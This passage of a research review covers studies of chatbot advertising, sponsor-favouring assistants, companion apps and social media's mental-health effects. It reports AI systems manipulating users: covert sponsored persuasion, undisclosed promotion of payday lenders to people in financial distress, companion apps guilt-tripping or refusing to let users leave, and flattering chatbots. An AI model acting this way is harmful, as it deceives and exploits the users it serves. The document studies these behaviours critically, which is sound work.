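*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer people making a real choice. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a catalogue of Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse on average than the rest, and people unaffected by promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

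Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first in its row of recommendations but described all books neutrally. The researchers instructed the other three versions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three also had a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and another was instructed to hide the persuasion.

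| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
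| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from search to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect, from about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance to 21, and also roughly halved detection.

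The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and they accounted for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored (80.1%).

The warning and label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may still help somewhat. But they did not cancel out the persuasion, since more than half of the people told about it still chose a sponsored book.

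To measure how much people valued the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions, so people the chatbot had persuaded did not value their books less. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

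This resembles the test applied earlier to the gardening feed, which asked whether a person would still be content with their choice after learning how they had been influenced. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. But about two-thirds of participants had already taken the dollar, and their decisions are weak evidence of whether they felt manipulated. The stakes were also low, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so being steered towards a sponsored book left readers no worse off on average. In a real market, the companies that can pay most for promotion may be those with the highest profit margins, so following a chatbot's advice could be expensive.

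The 61% figure does not estimate the effect of advertising in ChatGPT. The chatbots were instructed to persuade, which OpenAI says its advertisements do not do, and none of the five versions tested a labelled box below an independent answer. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. This is closer to the version with a warning and a label, except that the user has chosen to talk to the seller and has less reason to expect neutral advice.

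### Models with a sponsor in their instructions

Many businesses build assistants on other companies' models and may have commercial partners to favour. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how 23 models behave in such assistants when the business has a partner to favour. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests in May on ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

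In the main test, the model acted as the assistant of a travel site that had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues found that most of their models recommended the sponsored flight. In the reproduction, models recommended it between 17% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Other tests involved a user who had already chosen the cheaper airline, a pupil with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, and a person in financial distress. In the last two, the instructions told the model to promote its sponsors.

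| What the model did | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight after the user chose the other | 42% | 45% |
| In those cases, failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a sponsored study tool to the pupil | 68% | 31% |
| Promoted a payday lender to the person in financial distress | 96% | 100% |

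The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. Payday lenders offer short-term loans, often at very high interest. The maths averages combine very different results. GPT-4o promoted a study tool in only 4% of trials and one small open model in 1%, while two other models always promoted one. So a model that rarely promotes an unnecessary product to a pupil may still promote a harmful one to someone short of money.

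For the maths and lending tests, Maier and colleagues counted replies that contained a sponsor's name or certain phrases such as "payday loan". This method would count a warning against payday loans as promotion, but they read 30 random replies and estimated that such errors inflated the figures by less than 2%. Another model judged the flight replies. In an early version of the reproduction, the judging model reached its output limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65%. GPT-4o also recommended the sponsored flight less often in the reproduction than in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated it in between.

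Asking for a neutral comparison table first almost eliminated the bias towards sponsored flights. This request, about 30 tokens long (short pieces of text, often whole words), reduced the rate of recommending sponsored flights from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in the OpenAI models. Recommending a flight at twice the price is hard to justify when the prices are side by side. But people will make such a request only if they suspect a bias, and most participants in the e-book experiments did not suspect one.

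Maier and colleagues suggest that price-comparison sites and better public understanding of AI could limit overpriced recommendations, but that neither would solve the payday-loan problem. A distressed person needs to hear that the loan may be a bad idea, and a table comparing lenders would not include that warning. They see safety training as the only remaining protection in such cases.

In the tests, many models acted in a sponsor's interests when their instructions encouraged it, but the tests did not measure how often companies give such instructions. The results are more relevant to shopping and travel assistants than to ChatGPT, whose advertising system operates separately from its answers.

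### The dispute over advertising in chatbots

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that running a chatbot for more than a billion people a week is expensive, and advertisements help pay for those who cannot or will not subscribe. The company also says advertisements can introduce users to useful products and help small businesses compete. Ji and colleagues' economic model gives the first argument some support, because advertising in their example brings a useful service to people whom a subscription-only firm would not serve.

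Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the advertising test began and explained why in the *New York Times* in February 2026. Hitzig did not consider advertising inherently wrong and expected the first version to follow OpenAI's principles, but worried that later versions might not, because depending on advertising gives a company strong incentives to override its own rules, as Hitzig believed Facebook had done. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, believing it had no hidden agenda. Hitzig warned that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. Hitzig's alternatives included using revenue from businesses to subsidise free access, and giving an independent body binding power over how the company uses personal data.

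The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes a similar prediction about format, doubting that advertisers will remain content with a labelled box. It cites a remark in OpenAI's January announcement that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions directly. The prediction has since partly come true. Sponsored Agents have made advertising in ChatGPT conversational, although the conversation starts only when a user clicks, and OpenAI still says that its ordinary answers are independent.

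Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, announced in February 2026 that it would not carry advertisements. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A chatbot without advertising would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, whereas one with advertising would have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept separate from the chatbot's answers create an incentive to increase use, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one. The company also had a commercial interest in this contrast, which it made the theme of its Super Bowl commercials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials dishonest. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so its choice does not show that a company could serve a billion free users without advertising.

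In a 2023 essay on AI and trust, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that people will treat conversational AI as a friend when it is a service that may secretly work for someone else. Schneier asked whether a chatbot recommends an airline because the airline offers the best deal or because the AI company receives a kickback, which is almost exactly what Wu and colleagues later tested. Schneier does not think companies' promises are enough, and calls for laws on transparency, legal duties of loyalty for services that hold personal data, and AI models built by public bodies.

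Much of this disagreement is about the future. OpenAI's critics mostly do not claim that its current advertisements change its answers, and no one can tell from its published principles what it will do under pressure to reach $100 billion a year.

### Steering purchases and prolonging use

The dispute often conflates two harms. A chatbot that steers purchases can cost people money, or worse if the product is harmful. One that prolongs use can make people lose time and sleep, and may encourage emotional dependence, meaning a reliance on the chatbot that harms users or takes the place of other people. Either can happen without the other. A shopping assistant might persuade someone to buy in two messages, while a companion chatbot with no advertisements might keep someone talking all night.

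How advertisers pay affects which harm is more likely. According to OpenAI, by August most ChatGPT ad campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on results such as purchases. This makes OpenAI's incentives more like a search engine's than a feed's. OpenAI still benefits somewhat from longer use, especially as some advertisers pay for views instead of clicks.

The experiments described here tested only steering, and none measured whether advertising leads a company to make its chatbot more flattering or harder to leave. OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures. Outsiders also cannot check whether it keeps its promise not to optimise for time spent.

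If OpenAI kept advertisements from a random group of users for a year, it could measure how people respond to seeing them. But this experiment would miss the effect critics fear most, that the pursuit of advertising revenue would change how OpenAI trains its models. Both groups would be using the same chatbot, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that change.

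## Studies of emotional reliance on chatbots

Some people say goodbye before leaving a companion chatbot (one built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support), which they don't usually do when leaving a website. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chat records and found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave but is still reading, and many companion apps reply in ways that make leaving harder.

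### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which were emotionally manipulative.

| App | Advertising at the time | Paid extras at the time | Manipulative replies |
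|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The rate of manipulative replies was 37.4% across the first five apps, and 31.2% with Flourish, a wellness app, included. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, it refused to let the user go, sometimes by describing itself grabbing their arm.

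Emotional manipulation can be profitable even for apps without advertising. Replika and Character.ai carried no advertisements but sold premium features, and more than a quarter of their replies were manipulative. The three apps with advertising had the two highest rates of manipulation and the lowest rate above zero, so six apps are too few to show whether advertising makes the problem worse. Chai's low rate is surprising because its maker has described training its chatbots for engagement.

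In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Language models can learn guilt-tripping from human writing, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can prevent such replies if it wants to.

### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The software randomly chose one of six replies. Participants could then end the conversation immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

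| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The paper reports an increase in messages of up to 14 times, although its averages imply nearly 16. The multiple is so large because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. The hint added about three messages and 80 seconds. If it worked every night for a year, it would add about eight hours, but nobody has tested whether it keeps working on the same person.

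Participants then rated how the reply made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many stayed polite, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

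A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hint and a neutral farewell. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not depend on an established relationship. The hint closely fits the earlier definition of emotional manipulation, because it uses curiosity to delay people who have already decided to leave, and the company benefits.

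In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The average was 46 out of 100 for the neutral farewell, 74 for the grabbed arm and 70 for the claim to need the user. The hint, which had prolonged use most, averaged 43, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral farewell, so it seemed to lose the company no goodwill. The participants were only imagining themselves as users, but the result weakens the argument that companies will avoid manipulation for fear of losing customers, because that fear may deter only the crude kinds.

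### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A delayed exit is a minor harm in itself, but weeks of chatbot use could also make people lonelier or more dependent. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI tested this with 981 adults in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining one of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (any topic, set personal topics or set impersonal topics).

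Loneliness fell very slightly on average, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could discuss anything. The adjustment makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because the assigned version affected how long people used ChatGPT. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so a more expressive voice seems to raise engagement.

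The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT longer (average daily use ranged from one minute to 28) finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But Fang and colleagues randomised the mode and the topic, not the amount of use. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week would not remove that confounding. A proper test would randomly assign people to different amounts of use.

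### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer but without randomising anything. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how far chatting had become part of daily life, whether people used the chatbots for companionship, and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on any of these measures at the start tended to score high on the same measure a year later.

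The researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being after accounting for earlier well-being and later use. They did find a small indirect association of −0.02 or −0.03 standard deviations, depending on the measure. People who used the chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and those who used them more a year later tended to have lower well-being.

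Zhang and colleagues also examined whether chatbots displace human company. In the second survey, people one standard deviation (SD) above average in how intensively they used the chatbots spent 0.17 SD less time than average with other people. People one SD above average in time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD higher than average. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives an indirect association of about −0.02, which is the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through time with other people.

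The multiplication is sound, but it does not show what caused what. Chatting may crowd out friends and so lower well-being. Alternatively, a person who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot, or a move to a new city might have caused all three changes. The figures fit all three explanations because the second survey measured chatbot use, human company and well-being at the same time. The claim that curiosity kept people talking after a goodbye rests on a similar calculation, although in that study the researchers at least chose the chatbot's reply at random.

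The study also lost 63% of its original participants, which adds to the doubt. Most of those who dropped out had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, and participants with heavier use or higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

### Warmth and memory

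Other trials have changed the chatbot's behaviour directly, which gives firmer evidence about design. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They identified a pattern in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponded to jokes, displays of emotion and personal interest in the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics.

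At first, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Using a warm version for four weeks made no difference to their emotional health (0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05). Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off.

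Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The pattern is an early warning sign that the researchers defined themselves and falls well short of a diagnosis. They identified it from small changes in participants' ratings over four weeks.

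People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory mostly did not affect their attachment and had no effect on their health. This does not contradict the simulations in which chatbots used notes to single out vulnerable users, because those chatbots had been rewarded in training for exploiting the notes and this one had not.

People who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Fang and colleagues similarly found slightly greater loneliness among people assigned to personal topics. Both effects are small, but they count against the assumption that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot helps.

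### Flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattery by chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either used no chatbot or discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed whatever the user thought, another set out several views without taking sides, and the third challenged the user. Many of the dilemmas involved doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

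Users of the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD). The two groups spent as much time with other people and reported similar moods. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Users of the neutral version felt clearly better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but among users of the flattering one the difference was very small. This explanation is based on another indirect association. The comparison was also between two chatbots, so it does not show whether users of the flattering version were less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot.

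In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that let users choose, or trained its chatbot on their choices, would therefore tend to end up with the flattering version, which left people less satisfied with their friends. The effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with few friends or a particular trust in AI, so the problem may extend beyond an obviously vulnerable minority.

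### Scoring chatbots for manipulation

Trials like these take months, and companies release new models faster than that. It is quicker to send many models the same messages and score the replies. Kirk and colleagues put 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each reply sought a relationship. Scores rose by about one point a year. On the trial's scale, which runs from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3, not far from the 0.5 at which attachment peaked.

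A model can seek a relationship without manipulating its user, though, and a friendly one may let the user leave without protest. The goodbye audit tests for manipulation more directly because it checks for specific conduct when the user's wishes are clear. Fang and colleagues used software to classify the messages ChatGPT sent during their trial. It flagged about 14% of messages from the expressive voice for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text messages. Some of that gap may arise because a voice system can cut people off before they finish a thought.

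Like the safety tests discussed earlier, scripted tests can miss behaviour that depends on a user's stored history. In a stricter audit, testers would supply such histories and continue for many sessions before saying goodbye. They would also need to repeat the audit regularly, because any update can change the apps' replies.

### Why some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness

The researcher who led the goodbye study also led one of the more encouraging studies, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and were less lonely after the conversations than before them. They also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

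Two trials with other comparison groups found no lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-year students in Canada. For two weeks, one group talked daily to a supportive chatbot called Sam, another texted daily with a randomly chosen fellow student, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did improve students' mood more than the journal did. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

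*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 Americans to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they did not score higher on a standard measure of social health. A trial of this size could have missed a small effect in either direction.

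| Study | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 1 week | The same people just before each chat | Less lonely afterwards |
| UBC | 2 weeks | A journal, or texting a student | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No difference in social health |
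| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | Lighter users | Slightly lower well-being, cause unknown |

Much of the apparent conflict between findings comes from differences in when studies measure loneliness. Suppose someone's loneliness is 40 points before a chat, 33 afterwards and 40 again the next evening. A study that measures loneliness before and after each chat will find a benefit of seven points every day, while one that compares the first evening with the last will find none. Both would be right, because each chat relieves loneliness for a while without reducing it in the long run.

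As in the models of feeds, the answer also depends on what a person would otherwise do. A chatbot may be better than sitting alone but worse than texting a classmate. Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already relied on general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One could not afford $200 for therapy, and another did not want to tire friends with complaints. Participants valued an immediate, uncritical listener but also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many carried on despite knowing the risks. Interviews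 with 18 people cannot show how common this is. But for these users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot was often no support at all, a situation that few of the trials reproduced. A trial of the general public would also include few people in acute crisis, such as those in the suicide cases discussed later.

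## Population studies of mental health and drug use

Population studies follow people in their ordinary lives, sometimes for a decade, so they can detect slow or community-wide harm that short trials with individual volunteers miss. Their weakness is that people choose how much to use a product, and heavy users may differ from everyone else in other ways.

### Why heavy use and depression go together

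Many surveys find that teenagers who spend a lot of time on social media are somewhat more depressed than those who don't. Social media may have made them depressed. The depression may also have come first, since a depressed teenager may find seeing friends too much effort and stay in bed with a phone instead.

The link could also be due to confounding, where a third factor produces it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers live in homes with serious conflict, which makes them more likely both to become depressed and to escape into their phones. In the invented figures below, social media has no effect on anyone.

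| | Calm homes | Homes with conflict | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who are depressed | 16 of 160 (10%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 64 of 280 (23%) |
| Light users who are depressed | 64 of 640 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 96 of 720 (13%) |

Heavy users are depressed nearly twice as often overall, but the difference disappears within each kind of home. Researchers who have asked about conflict at home can adjust for this confounder by comparing people from similar homes, but they cannot adjust for factors they did not measure.

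Many studies measure problematic use with a version of the Bergen scale, which asks, for example, whether people use social media to lift a bad mood, feel restless without it and have failed to cut back. Depressed people have more bad moods to lift, so the questions may create part of the link between depression and problematic use. Estimates of addiction also depend heavily on the wording. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) describes a survey of adult Instagram users in which about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on the Bergen scale, while 18% felt at least somewhat addicted.

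### The spread of Facebook across American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. Individual students had no say in when their college got access, so the timing was a little like random assignment. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of students' health.

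Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of depressed students rises from 25% to 28% at a college that has just got Facebook, and from 22% to 23% at one that is still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. This comparison removes the influence of lasting differences between the colleges and of anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession. It assumes that, without Facebook, the share would have changed by the same amount at both colleges. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also used a comparison that does not require this assumption, between students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. They found that the harm grew with exposure.

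Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, about 22% of the estimated effect of losing a job. That is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect is somewhat larger than the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 deactivation trial. The two studies measured different outcomes, but one would expect such a gap if part of the harm came from other people being on the platform, because a person who leaves alone would still be exposed to that part.

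Braghieri and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with other students. The harm was greater among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students might feel left out when they saw what their classmates were doing.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out that the Facebook of 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content, so any harm it did was not caused by a ranking score or infinite scroll. The study is good evidence that a social network can make a community slightly more depressed, but it does not directly test engagement-based ranking, which might do more harm or less.

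### Following the same children over years

Several of the largest recent studies use the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which enrolled about 11,800 American children aged nine or ten between 2016 and 2018 and has assessed them every year since. In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) used the first four assessments to compare each child with their own average. They asked whether children who used social media more than usual had more depressive symptoms than usual a year later. This comparison removes the influence of everything that stays constant in a child's life, whether or not the study measured it.

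In the first year, when the children averaged only a few minutes of social media a day, there was no clear link with depressive symptoms. In the second year, a child whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above their own norm had depressive symptoms 0.07 SD above their norm the following year. For use in the third year, the figure was 0.09 SD. Nagata and colleagues call these effects medium-sized by the conventions of such studies. The larger one is less than a quarter of a point on a scale where the average child scored 1.69.

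Depressive symptoms did not predict later use in any year, which counts against the idea that depression drives children of this age to social media. The result does not rule out a third factor that changes from year to year, such as puberty or a falling-out with friends. Children reported their own use and parents reported the symptoms, so a child's low mood could not inflate both measures, though parents may miss many symptoms.

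As the children grew older, the relationship seems to have run in both directions. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports a newer analysis in which Jason Nagata's team examined 11,279 ABCD participants over five years from an average age of 12. The team measured problematic use instead of hours. In the middle teens, a rise in problematic use tended to precede a rise in depression, and a rise in depression tended to precede a rise in problematic use, mainly among girls. The team found no such cycle for anxiety. *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* also linked social media to depression but not to anxiety, although it studied the same cohort and so is not independent confirmation.

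The most alarming ABCD result links addictive screen use to suicidal behaviour. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) followed 4,285 children and grouped them by how their addictive use changed over time. Children whose addictive use of social media kept rising were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose use stayed low, and those who reached a high peak were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at about age ten was not linked to these outcomes. About 5% of participants reported suicidal behaviours, which include making plans, according to WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows*. A doubled risk would therefore mean roughly seven or eight children in 100 instead of three or four. The researchers tracked addictive use up to the same year in which they recorded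 suicidal behaviours, so addictive use could be an early sign of a crisis rather than its cause.

*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne through annual surveys. It compared teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one hour, adjusting for the previous year's depression, anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep, exercise and social media use. A year later, 6.3 more in every 100 of the heavier users had high depressive symptoms (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9). Among girls aged 12 to 13, the difference was 10.8, but this estimate was less precise (2.7 to 18.9). The study found no clear pattern for self-harm. Nearly four-fifths of participants had skipped at least one question or survey, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers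 statistically.

### The dispute over teenage distress

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to figures that Braghieri and colleagues cite. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media and smartphones are a major cause of such increases, especially among girls. The researchers Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski find links between these technologies and young people's mental health that are small, mixed or hard to interpret.

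Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same data. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If the teenagers were split into heavier-using and lighter-using halves, about 52% of the heavier users would fall in the unhappier half of the whole group. Haidt and Twenge object that such figures combine social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation for girls and social media alone at up to about 0.2, which would raise the 52% to 56%.

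Haidt's best argument is that neither number measures the main harm. If a girl's whole class has moved its social life onto Instagram, she and her classmates lose out whether or not she joins. Comparing heavy with light users in the class would reveal little of this harm, because the move has hurt both groups. Students who would pay to have everyone on campus leave TikTok, but would not pay to be the only one who leaves, seem to be in a similar position. The Facebook rollout is the best test of this argument because it changed whole colleges at once. Braghieri and colleagues calculate, on what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would make it an important cause, but other causes would have to explain about three-quarters of the rise.

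Odgers disputed Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in a 2024 review in *Nature*. Odgers wrote that researchers had looked hard for large effects and not found them, and that where studies did find links over time, these suggested that already troubled teenagers used social media more or differently. Nagata and colleagues' 2025 results contradict the second point, at least for children under 13, but the first has held up better. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* cites an eight-year study in which time on social media did not predict changes in teenagers' depression. The paper itself found that depressive symptoms grew in young adolescents who reacted badly to seeing others do better, however much they used social media. Hales, in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, reports that in a three-year study of 653 teenagers, girls who used social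 media early even had higher self-esteem.

A December 2023 report by a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media to be changing adolescents' health at the population level, though it accepted that some young people are harmed. The newer cohort studies strengthen the case for a small average effect that is larger in early adolescence, but they do not support the idea that individual use explains most teenage distress. In the Australian cohort, about half of the girls aged 17 to 18 used social media for more than two hours a day, and 40% to 50% had high depressive symptoms at 18. Heavy use across adolescence was associated with an estimated 6.7 extra cases per 100 girls. Even if this whole difference were causal, getting every heavy user below an hour a day would prevent high depressive symptoms in only about three girls in 100.

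Haidt could correctly reply that this calculation counts only the effect of each girl's own social media use on her. Cohort studies of individuals cannot settle whether other people's use also affects her. A better test would compare communities that restricted social media at different times, just as the colleges gained access to it at different times.

The two sides also agree more than their public dispute suggests. Orben and Przybylski co-wrote a 2022 study of more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21, which reported that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages. For girls, those ages were 11 to 13, close to the ages at which the Australian estimates peak.

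### Posts that make drug use look normal

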